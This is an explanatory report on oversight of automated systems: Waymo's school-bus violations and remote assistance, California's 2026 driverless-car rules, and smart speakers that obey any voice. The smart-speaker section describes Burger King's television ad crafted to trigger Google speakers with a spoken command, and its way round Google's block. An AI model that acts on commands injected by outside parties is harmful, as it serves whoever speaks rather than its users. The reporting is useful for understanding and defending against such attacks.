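| Stopping | The software had already stopped the car. The worker could probably have kept it there by answering "Yes". |
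| Answering | Waymo, as the car's registered owner |

The school district mails tickets to a vehicle's registered owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Between August and the following March, it issued 25 tickets to Waymo, and the company paid each one on time, a district official told The Texas Tribune (2026).

The worker saw much less of the drive than the safety driver at Tempe, who sat in the car for the whole trip. But the worker's task was easier, because the car was standing still and a mistaken "Yes" would have caused only a short wait.

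### A recall for a different fault

A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software over a fault in how its cars behaved around school buses, which it explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software was designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A version that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove off while the bus's stop arm was still out. In terms of the tracking condition, the software responded to a real reason, keeping out of the bus's way, but ranked it above the more important reason to stay stopped.

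Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. By that date the cameras on Austin's buses had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars, so some of those violations may have had another cause.

The update kept the software from prioritizing clearing the road over staying stopped for a bus, but it did not protect against a wrong answer from a person. On East Oltorf Street, the software had stopped the car correctly, and it moved the car only after a worker replied that the signals were not active.

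The violations continued, and the district told The Independent in January that it had counted 24 since the start of the school year. On 25 March another Waymo passed a bus while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The NTSB added the case to its investigation. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo had refused.

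NHTSA had opened its first inquiry in October 2025, after a news report about a Waymo that drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. On 3 December it sent Waymo a long list of questions in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked what part remote assistance played around school buses, and what criteria the software or a remote worker could use to decide that a car may pass one, a decision the worker in Novi got wrong 40 days later.

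In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays. It is also better evidence for Austin than for other cities. All 519 of Austin's buses carry cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, whereas Atlanta has depended on people who happened to see a violation.

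On 30 November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars over two other faults. One was that the cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Here too, they stopped correctly and then moved off too early.

### Giving advice and driving from a distance

Remote assistance leaves the driving to the car's software, whereas in remote driving a worker elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates. Most of what the public knows about how companies use the two comes from their letters to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts who questioned seven companies in February 2026.

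Waymo described its process in its letter to Markey. The software requests help when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently continue alone. The request goes to a worker certified to handle that kind. Meanwhile, the software keeps controlling the car and looking for an answer, and it usually finds one before the worker replies. Otherwise, the worker answers within seconds, then returns to a pool until another car sends a request. The tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

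Other companies use similar methods. At Motional, a robotaxi developer, a worker can approve the car's own plan or propose another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. If that fails, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone out to it. The driverless truck company Aurora (2026) told Markey that if a truck's request gets no response, the truck will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

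Remote staff also help after a crash. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. A worker in Novi called emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

Tesla also allows remote driving. It told Markey that its staff may take direct control as a last resort, for example to move a car that has stopped in a dangerous place. They can take over only when the car is at a standstill, and the car will not go faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool for getting a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road. A worker can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

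Whether a remote worker is driving or assisting depends on who operates the controls, and that is not always the person whose judgement matters most. A Tesla worker who inches a car out of a junction is driving it but may decide very little. The worker in Novi never operated the Waymo's controls, but its software drove past the bus only after the worker answered.

### What the companies told Markey

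Senator Edward J. Markey's office published its findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Only Waymo had remote staff overseas. About half of its remote workers are based in two cities in the Philippines, and they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Connection delays varied between companies. All seven had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but his office thought the Austin incident put this in doubt.

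Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its software drives, since the software resolves most of them itself. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said that companies count requests differently, so the numbers could mislead. Both points are reasons to publish the numbers with definitions rather than withhold them.

Outsiders can't tell from Waymo's staffing figures whether its cars need help constantly or hardly ever. Waymo said in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which together drove more than four million miles a week. That is about 43 cars per worker, far too many for one person to supervise. But if each request took 30 seconds of a worker's time, 70 people working around the clock could handle 1.4 million requests a week, or one for about every three miles driven. The actual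 number may be far lower.

### Would distance or delay have made a difference?

Markey's office suggested that the worker in the Austin case might have lacked an American licence or received outdated images over a slow connection, but neither explanation fits the known facts well.

The worker was in Michigan, so overseas staffing did not cause this mistake. Waymo requires all its remote staff to hold a driving licence, and someone working in Michigan would normally have an American one. A licence shows that a person knows the rules of the road, but that would have been of limited use here because the question was what the worker could see, not whether the car was allowed to pass. A driving test does not check whether someone can spot a stop arm on a screen.

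Delay explains the wrong answer just as poorly. The table gives the delays the companies reported to Markey and how far a car travels during each delay at 35 mph, the speed limit on East Oltorf Street.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Distance at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds (worst case 500) | 1.6 to 2.2 m (7.8 m) |
| Waymo, from the United States | 150 milliseconds | 2.3 m |
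| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | 3.1 m |
| Waymo, from the Philippines | 250 milliseconds | 3.9 m |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to worker, 80 back | 4.7 m, 1.3 m |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 milliseconds | 5.2 m |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | |

A car at 35 mph moves 3.9 metres in 250 milliseconds, but the Waymo in Austin was standing still. Outdated images could have misled the worker only if the bus had switched on its signals in the last fraction of a second, or if the connection had stalled. The NTSB has reported neither, and several cars had time to drive past the bus before the worker answered.

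Even when a car is moving, a remote assistance worker's location makes little difference. An answer from the Philippines arrives a tenth of a second later than one from Michigan, and a car at 35 mph moves 1.6 metres in that time. If the worker takes three seconds to look and decide, the car moves 47 metres. An answer from either country would come too late to prevent a collision, and Waymo does not use remote assistance for this purpose.

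Delay matters much more in remote driving, where a late picture leads directly to late steering. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car moves 1.3 metres in that time, enough to hit a kerb or a parked car. Tesla had the most reason of the seven companies to answer Markey's questions about delay and about crashes in which remote staff had played a part, but it answered neither.

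Markey's office raises other concerns about overseas staff, including data protection and hacking, but the Austin case provides no evidence about them. American investigators may also find it harder to question a worker in the Philippines than one in Michigan. That is a better reason for caution about overseas staff than an extra tenth of a second of delay.

The wrong answer may have had more ordinary causes, such as a poor camera view of the bus, passing cars that made it look as though the bus was not signalling, or a worker who was rushing or not paying attention. The NTSB has not yet identified a cause. If it finds only human error, people could overlook Waymo's choices about what to show the worker and how much weight to give one answer, as Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would predict.

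### When software can reject advice

The companies all say their software makes the final decision. Waymo's cars can use or reject advice, and the company tests this before each software release. It told Markey about a car that delayed following a worker's suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, wrote that its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

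This safeguard works well for a suggested path, because the software can compare the path with the positions of the objects around the car. A factual answer is harder to check, especially when the software most needs one. It asked about the bus because it was unsure whether the signals were active, so it had no firm conclusion of its own to check the worker's answer against.

Markey's office is therefore right that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance, though one case cannot show how often the safeguard fails. Waymo could reply that illegally passing a school bus is not necessarily dangerous. In its recall filing about the earlier fault, it said its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus.

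Drivers have to stop for a school bus because a child may run out from where nobody can see them. In Santa Monica, a girl ran into the road from between two vehicles. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, which probably spared her a serious injury, but a stopped car would not have hit her.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's broader defence is its crash record. It told Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo compares its crashes per mile with a human rate that it estimates from police crash records and traffic data, adjusted for where its cars drive.

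Small errors in that estimate could not account for a 90 percent difference. If the estimate holds, replacing human drivers with Waymos prevents many injuries, while nobody has been hurt in the known school bus violations. That weakens the case for taking the cars off the road at school times, because some of their passengers would travel with human drivers instead. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and Waymo's 25 tickets are well under 1 percent of that.

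But Waymo calculated the comparison itself, and the human rate is an estimate. The distance, 127 million miles, is also too short to compare death rates reliably. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so one would expect only one or two over that distance.

The figure also combines many versions of the software. Waymo's record before September 2025 did not show that a new release would make cars drive off in front of school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the self-driving safety specialist Koopman argues that if the behaviour was new, miles driven with older software were not evidence that the new release was safe. A company with an excellent injury record can still have a poor record on a particular rule. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo committed school bus violations at perhaps ten times the rate of human drivers, though he does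 not show the calculation.

Passing a bus without hitting anyone also doesn't count as a crash, so the worker's mistake in January did not change Waymo's crash rate. That rate measures the software and the remote staff together, so it cannot show how safe the cars would be without human help, or how often that help makes them less safe.

### Disclosure, training and a rule to wait

Markey announced that he was drafting a law on remote staff, covering their location and qualifications, connection delays, and what companies must report. He also asked NHTSA to investigate (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026)). The reporting requirements would be the most relevant to what happened in Austin. A count of requests per mile would help, but regulators also need to know how often remote staff give a wrong answer and how often the software acts on it. Companies could measure this by having a second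 worker check a random sample of recorded answers.

Training remote workers is more promising than requiring an American driving licence, though a licence is a reasonable minimum for people who interpret American roads. May Mobility turns its workers' mistakes into simulations for others to practise on, and Motional trains its remote staff for about 60 days. Waymo could test its staff on recorded scenes of school buses, including some where other cars illegally drive past. California's 2026 rules also set duties for remote staff. Neither a licence nor training will prevent every mistake by people who answer question after question within seconds.

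Koopman proposes remedies that do not depend on the remote worker. He wants a clear rule for when a company must take its cars off the road for repeatedly breaking a traffic law, and he wants people outside the company to have a say. States could give self-driving fleets penalty points, as they do human drivers, and the federal government could require the cars to pass a school bus test. A points system would have to allow for distance, since a fleet that drives four million miles a week will collect more tickets than any person. But a software fault can spread to 3,000 other cars, unlike one driver's careless habits.

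The most direct remedy is for the car to wait whenever a worker's answer conflicts with its sensor data. Waiting for a bus that is not signalling delays the car by perhaps a minute, but passing one that is signalling may kill a child. Waymo could therefore let the car proceed on a single "No" only if the software had already estimated that active signals were unlikely. Otherwise the car would wait until the bus drove off or a second worker had looked.

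The same rule would cause trouble if it applied to every kind of question. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and held up traffic, partly because so many were requesting confirmation from remote staff at once. A stationary car can also block an ambulance. The rule suits school buses because the wait is short and the car can detect when it ends, as the stop arms fold in and the bus drives away.

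## California's 2026 rules for cars with nobody to ticket

Austin's school district could ticket Waymo for passing its buses because those tickets go to a vehicle's registered owner. Police in California could not ticket the owner for most driving offences. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over. According to Carrier Management (2025), they wrote no ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", and instead told the company about the "glitch".

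California police could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, such as speeding or running a red light, because they had to issue the ticket to a person with a driving licence. A parking ticket needs only a car, so San Francisco could still fine Waymo for where its cars stopped. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that the city gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, which cost the company $957,008.

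California closed part of this gap with Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law, and with rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026. The DMV issues the permits that companies need to test driverless cars or carry passengers in them, so it can also take a company's cars off the road.

### A blackout, a dragged pedestrian and sleeping passengers

The main complaint was about stopped cars, not illegal turns. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to a briefing for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). One car may account for several of those stops. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.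 The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself.

An earlier case showed how much the DMV depends on what a company tells it. In August 2023, another state agency allowed Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, to carry paying passengers in San Francisco around the clock. Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine. At that time the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It didn't want to do either, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

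On 2 October 2023, a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then drove on and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had shown a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise had to answer for what its car did after the first impact and for its own account of the crash. It never regained permission to run cars without a human driver, and General Motors later gave up the robotaxi service.

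Passengers have also set off emergency calls by falling asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) reports that Ditto Kasendar was riding home from a birthday party in Los Angeles when firefighters opened the door and asked if he was OK. Someone asleep on the back seat can look much like someone who has collapsed, and a robotaxi has no driver to turn round and speak to them.

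### From the roadside to the regulator

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. In these rules, the manufacturer is the company responsible for the driving system, which for a Waymo Jaguar is Waymo. California's DMV explained the procedure to companies in a memo, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The last two rows of the table draw on the legislative briefing and on statements by the DMV's spokesman.

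| Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|
| Officer | Sees an alleged violation and may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming |
| Officer | Leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or hands it to an employee who comes to the scene; without a traffic stop, sends it to the company's address |
| Company | Passes the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the driving put people at risk of injury |
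| DMV | Reviews the incident, and may ask for video and for data on speed, braking and steering |
| DMV | Decides what the company must correct; may restrict or suspend its permit if it cannot correct the fault or keeps breaking the law |

The notice must confirm that the car was driving itself and give the alleged violation, the licence plate, and the time and place. If this procedure had existed in 2025, the San Bruno officers still could not have fined anybody, but they could have put a notice in the car, and the DMV would have learned of the U-turn within three days.

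### No set penalty

A company that fails to pass on a notice may lose its permit, but the rules set no penalty for the traffic violation itself. California State Assembly staff contrasted this with a human driver's ticket, which brings a fine and, after enough violations, a suspended licence. They found it unclear what, if anything, the DMV would do about a notice. According to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*, Assembly Bill 1777 was originally meant to let police ticket driverless cars, but legislators weakened it late in the process.

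The department's spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, defended the approach in the Los Angeles Times article *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), saying that the manufacturer is the one that can correct the car's behaviour and that the department may act against the company's permit if it doesn't. Waymo had already told the newspaper that California's regulators oversee it closely and that it designs its software to respect the rules of the road. When the rules came out, Waymo said only that it was reviewing them and appreciated the chance to help inform the state's approach, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

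Groveman has a point, because fines do not seem to have had much effect on Waymo. Its parking tickets in San Francisco, at about $115 each, rose from roughly 11 a day in 2025 to 21 a day in the first half of 2026. The fleet was growing, so each car may have parked no worse than before. But Waymo paid nearly a million dollars in parking fines over those 18 months, and it probably treats them as a running cost.

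Arizona and Texas, where most of the country's other driverless cars operate, made it clearer than California who gets the ticket. An order that Arizona's governor signed shortly before the Tempe crash allowed police to cite whoever tests or operates a fully driverless car if the car breaks traffic law. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the driving system as the operator under traffic law, even if that owner is nowhere near the car. Waymo's school bus violations in Austin continued despite the tickets.

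A regulator that can restrict a company's permit has much more power over it than police who can only write tickets. The weakness of California's approach is that it depends entirely on the department's judgement. Neither companies nor the public can tell how many notices would lead the department to restrict a permit. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington & Burling, notes that the department may revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk" but that the rules do not define the term. A published threshold, like the penalty points Koopman proposed, would leave less to discretion. A law can also provide for both fines and permit powers, as Britain's 2024 Act does.

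No count of the notices police have issued since July appears to be public. Comparing such a count with the miles each company drives would be the easiest way to find out whether the cars are breaking fewer traffic laws.

### A notice that travels through the accused

The DMV relies on companies to pass on the notices they receive, which is odd after the claims about Cruise's video. Police forces do not have to send the department a copy, and the legislative briefing found it unclear how an officer could check that a company had passed a notice on.

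Notices are perhaps more likely to get lost than to be deliberately hidden. A company that hides a notice risks its permit to avoid a penalty that may never come, and the officer who wrote the notice can expose it. But the 72 hours run from "receipt", which the department's memo does not define for a paper notice left in an empty car. The car may carry passengers all night before an employee opens the compartment. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, describes a Waymo that drove through San Francisco in November with a parking ticket still stuck to its windscreen.

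The officer could solve both problems at little cost by photographing the notice and sending the photo to the DMV at the same time. The department could then check that the company received its copy.

### The freeway order

The April rules also gave the DMV milder powers than suspending a permit. It can now cut the number of cars a company runs, limit the areas, road types, hours or weather in which they drive, or require a person on board. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data showing that it has dealt with the problem. The restrictions resemble those in the voluntary deal with Cruise, but a company cannot refuse them.

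The department used them on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. Six days earlier, three Waymos had driven into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Groveman called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety".

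Waymo's cars had also entered construction zones on 18 May, and KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) quotes Groveman as saying that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) adds that Waymo paused its freeway rides in four cities in May and resumed them in late July, after updating its software. The update did not prevent the November incidents, just as an update had not ended the problem with school buses in Austin.

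Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that its cars hit nothing. The lack of injuries is less reassuring here than it would be after an illegal U-turn, because people work on foot inside a closed lane and rely on traffic staying out. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company can still use surface streets and plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To get the ban lifted, it must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

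The order partly rebuts the criticism that the rules lack meaningful penalties. It came within a week, stopped only the kind of driving that had gone wrong, and probably costs Waymo far more than a fine would. But it is weak evidence that the notices work. The department cited the incidents, not any notice, when it explained the order, and a video of one incident had spread widely on social media. A fault that nobody films and that puts nobody in obvious danger may have to recur many times before it leads to a restriction.

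### Remote drivers and remote assistants

California's rules also cover the people who help the cars remotely, and they distinguish two jobs, as the companies' letters to Senator Markey did. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department took its final definitions from SAE's standard after companies objected that its own did not match industry practice.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
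|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Performs some or all of the driving in real time | Gives the car information, advice or a new goal when it meets a situation it cannot manage, or alerts it that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition |
| Driving licence | Valid for that type of vehicle and held for three years, with no penalty points for negligent driving | Valid |
| What the company must tell the DMV | Which tasks remote drivers may do, in what circumstances, and how it assigns staff to them | Who its remote assistants are |

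People in either job must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency crews. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the requirements to cars in public service as well as those still in testing. The department also planned to include remote assistants in the permit requirements but dropped the plan.

The worker who gave the wrong answer about the school bus would count as a remote assistant in California, so the stricter licence conditions would not apply. Those conditions apply only to people who operate the controls, even when more depends on an assistant's judgement.

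Waymo's tool for slowly moving a stopped car off a fast road is harder to classify, because the worker starts the movement in real time but doesn't choose the speed or steer continuously. Which column of the table applies depends on whether that counts as part of the driving.

The DMV confirmed to the legislative committee that a foreign licence is valid, so Waymo's staff in the Philippines can keep advising cars in San Francisco. This seems a reasonable choice for assistants, since neither distance nor nationality explains the mistake in Austin. It is more doubtful for remote drivers, because delay matters more for them and it is hard to see how the department would check the driving record of someone with a foreign licence.

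The hours these people work may matter more. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. California's taxi drivers may drive for no more than 12 hours in any 24 without a break of at least six hours. The rules set no limit for remote drivers of robotaxis, though the work requires a kind of attention that people lose as they tire.

### Thirty seconds to answer, two minutes to give the order

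Since 1 July, companies must staff a dedicated phone line for emergency services whenever their cars are on public roads, and answer calls within 30 seconds. Emergency crews beside a car must also be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice link. Whoever answers the phone line or the voice link must know what the car is doing. A firefighter who finds a passenger slumped on the back seat could therefore ask the company about the trip.

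The limit applies to answering the call, not to moving the car. In the December blackout, Waymo's cars made about 50 stops of two minutes or more for every call from a dispatcher, so answering all 31 calls promptly would have dealt directly with only a fraction of them. The department had also proposed that companies disclose how quickly they retrieve stranded cars, from where and with how many staff, which were among the details San Francisco most needed that night. It dropped the proposal after companies said the details change too often, though it can still ask about a particular incident.

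Local emergency officials can now also close an area to driverless cars with an electronic message called a geofencing order. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or stay out. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) warns that a breach may lead to restrictions or a suspension. The two-minute limit applies only to giving the instruction, and a car stuck in traffic may take much longer to get out. In a blackout, the order would do little for a car already waiting at a dark traffic light, but it could keep more cars from joining it.

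When a car can neither drive itself nor follow advice, someone has to move it manually. Assembly Bill 1777 lets emergency crews do this if the car has an override system. The department wanted to require more, but dropped the idea after makers of cars without steering wheels or pedals said they could not comply. It accepted that NHTSA decides what equipment a vehicle must have.

### What the new reports will miss

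Under the 2018 rules, companies had to report crashes and "disengagements" to the DMV while testing, but not once they had a permit to carry the public. The duty therefore ended just as more people began to be exposed to the cars. Under either kind of permit, companies must now report crashes and miles driven.

The DMV dropped disengagement reports, which counted every time the software switched off or a test driver took over for safety. It concluded that the totals revealed little because they included routine precautions. Companies will instead report cases in which a test driver had to take over because the system failed. They must also report hard braking during tests on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second. Many crashes involving driverless cars are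 rear-end collisions, so identifying cars that often brake hard for no good reason could help prevent them.

The most useful new report covers immobilisations, which the department used to hear about from social media and the news. For each one, the company must state how long the car was stuck, what it tried before a person took over, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks. The company must also say whether several of its cars were stuck at the same time, as they were in the blackout.

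But the definition is narrow. A stop counts only if the car is in a live traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. According to the legislative briefing, Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips on the night of the blackout and returned to their depot. If they did so without a human driving them, most of the 1,593 stops would not qualify, no matter how long they blocked traffic. Counting every stop of two minutes or more in a traffic lane would fix this, and the companies evidently have the data.

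The listed reports also leave out how often cars ask remote assistants for help and how often the answer is wrong. After a mistake like the one in Austin, a company would have no crash or immobilisation to report, so the DMV would probably learn of it only if a police officer saw it or somebody posted a video.

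## Smart speakers that obey whoever they hear

In the cases so far, a person or a company had started each car's journey, but a smart speaker can act when nobody in the room wants anything from it. Its software reacts to any sound close enough to the wake word, whoever makes it, and cannot detect what people intend.

### A newsreader, a hamburger and a conversation about floors

In January 2017 a San Diego television station reported that a six-year-old in Dallas had ordered a doll's house through her family's Echo, Amazon's smart speaker. "I love the little girl saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse'", said the presenter, Jim Patton. According to the BBC's *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment*, his remark reportedly led Echo devices in some viewers' homes to try to order one too. Patton was describing an order rather than giving one, but "ordered me" differs from "order me" by only one consonant.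 The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017) gives his words as a command.

Several outlets quoted Patton's words, but the evidence of what happened in people's homes is much weaker. The Register reports only that many viewers complained to the station. Snopes (2017), a fact-checking site, found no confirmation of unwanted orders and noted that viewers would have had to say "yes" before Alexa bought anything. Some speakers probably woke up, but there is no good evidence that people across San Diego received doll's houses.

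Three months later, Burger King did the same thing on purpose. A 15-second television advertisement ended with an employee saying "OK, Google, what is the Whopper burger?" The company designed the line to activate Google's speakers and some Android phones near the television, according to NDTV's *Burger King's Whopper Ad Triggered Google Home Before Google Pulled the Plug*. The speakers read aloud from the Whopper's Wikipedia article, which Burger King had recently replaced with advertising copy, as Fortune (2017) reported. Other people then edited the article to list ingredients such as rat and toenail clippings. Google soon blocked the advertisement from activating its devices, but Burger King got around the block.

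Burger King directed the speaker in those homes, though nobody there meant to give it a command, and whoever had last edited Wikipedia chose part of what it read out. Google could stop it remotely, while the speaker's owner might not have known what was happening until it started talking about hamburgers.

The most serious of the three incidents happened in Portland, Oregon, in May 2018. A woman named Danielle told a local television station that one of her husband's employees in Seattle had urged the family to unplug their Alexa devices because somebody was hacking them. The employee had received a recording of the family discussing hardwood floors, according to Willamette Week's *Portland Family Says Their Amazon Alexa Recorded Private Conversations* (2018). Amazon blamed a series of errors. The table is based on the company's statement in Android Central's *An Amazon Echo sent someone's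 private conversation to one of their contacts* (2018).

| What the software detected in the family's conversation | What the Echo did next |
|---|---|
| A word that sounded like "Alexa" | Started treating speech as a command |
| A request to send a message | Asked aloud who the message was for |
| A name from the contact list | Asked aloud whether that name was right |
| The word "right" | Sent the recording |

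Amazon confirmed that the Echo had recorded the conversation and sent it, as the Associated Press reported in *Amazon* (2018). The family and the company agree on the outcome, but Amazon's account is the only evidence for the steps in between. Those steps are plausible because each question narrowed the range of possible answers. When the software is waiting for a name, it needs only a rough match with someone in the contact list, and after that only a yes or a no.

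### Why a speaker wakes up by mistake

For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr, Golla and colleagues gained access to the software of an Echo they had bought in 2017. Its wake-word program scored sounds from 0 to 1 and activated the speaker above 0.57. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counted as a near miss, and the speaker uploaded nothing. Amazon lowered the threshold to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or handling a call, presumably so that customers would not have to shout over the other sound, and accepted more unintended activations as a result.

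The other cause is that smart speakers accept commands from any voice. Manufacturers want visitors to be able to use them, so enrolling a voice does not limit who can activate the speaker. The assistant uses voice profiles to choose the right person's music or messages, and it treats an unfamiliar voice as a guest's.

In 2020, two research groups measured how often smart speakers activate by mistake, using recorded speech so that they could repeat the tests. For *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) twice played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows near popular speakers in the United States and Britain. In the worst case, they recorded 0.95 unintended activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. On some devices, one in ten activations lasted at least ten seconds. These figures replaced preliminary ones that the press had already quoted.

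Schönherr and colleagues put 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker. They attached a light sensor to each speaker's indicator light so a computer could log every activation. They played each 24-hour sample of television, news or other recorded speech twice, then replayed each suspicious passage ten times. Two people then checked that nobody in the passage had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander". The table gives the results for the English wake words over 13 samples, or 312 hours of audio.

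| Wake word | Accidental triggers | Example | Times someone really said the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | "Montana" | 0 |
| Alexa | 100 | "a lesson" | 6 |
| Computer | 80 | "commuter" | 43 |
| Amazon | 67 | A ringing phone | 67 |
| Echo | 43 | "Eddard" | 9 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 | "OK, cool" | 0 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | "a city" | 2 |

The choice of wake word matters, since the same model of Echo had more than twice as many accidental triggers with "Alexa" as with "Echo". The two-word phrases had the fewest accidental triggers. About six hours of recorded noise without speech or music triggered none of the speakers, so speech is the main cause.

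Schönherr and colleagues left the cases in the last column out of their count because the detector had worked correctly, but these cases matter as much as the accidental triggers. When a newsreader says "Amazon" in a story about the company or the rainforest, nobody at home is giving a command. The same was true in San Diego, where even a perfect wake-word detector would have responded to Patton.

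Manufacturers add a second check. When the speaker detects its wake word, it starts uploading sound, and a more powerful program on the company's servers checks for the word again. Amazon introduced its second check in May 2017, after the San Diego broadcast. For most wake words, the second check caught only about half of the accidental triggers, though it caught all but 8 of Cortana's nearly 200. The speaker sends the company a second or two of household conversation even when the check works, and the upload can last ten seconds or more when it fails.

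### How often it happens in homes

The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit over Alexa recordings, gives Amazon's own figures for false activations in three forms that sound very different. An Alexa device decides whether to wake about 2.4 million times a month, or roughly once a second, and wakes by mistake about once in every million decisions. That is one to three false activations per device per month, and they account for about 1 percent of all recordings. Amazon called them "exceedingly rare" internally but declined to call them "very rare" in public, because most customers would eventually experience one.

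The laboratory results suggest a much higher rate. Schönherr's group found 100 passages in 312 hours that could trigger "Alexa". At that rate, a household that watches television for four hours a day would hear about 38 such passages a month, and perhaps 19 would also get past the second check. The laboratory rate may be higher because the researchers counted a passage even if it woke the speaker only once in ten replays, and because their speakers stood a metre from constant talk, while many household speakers are in quiet bedrooms. Amazon may also have improved its software. The laboratory figures are better for comparing wake words than for estimating what happens in an average home.

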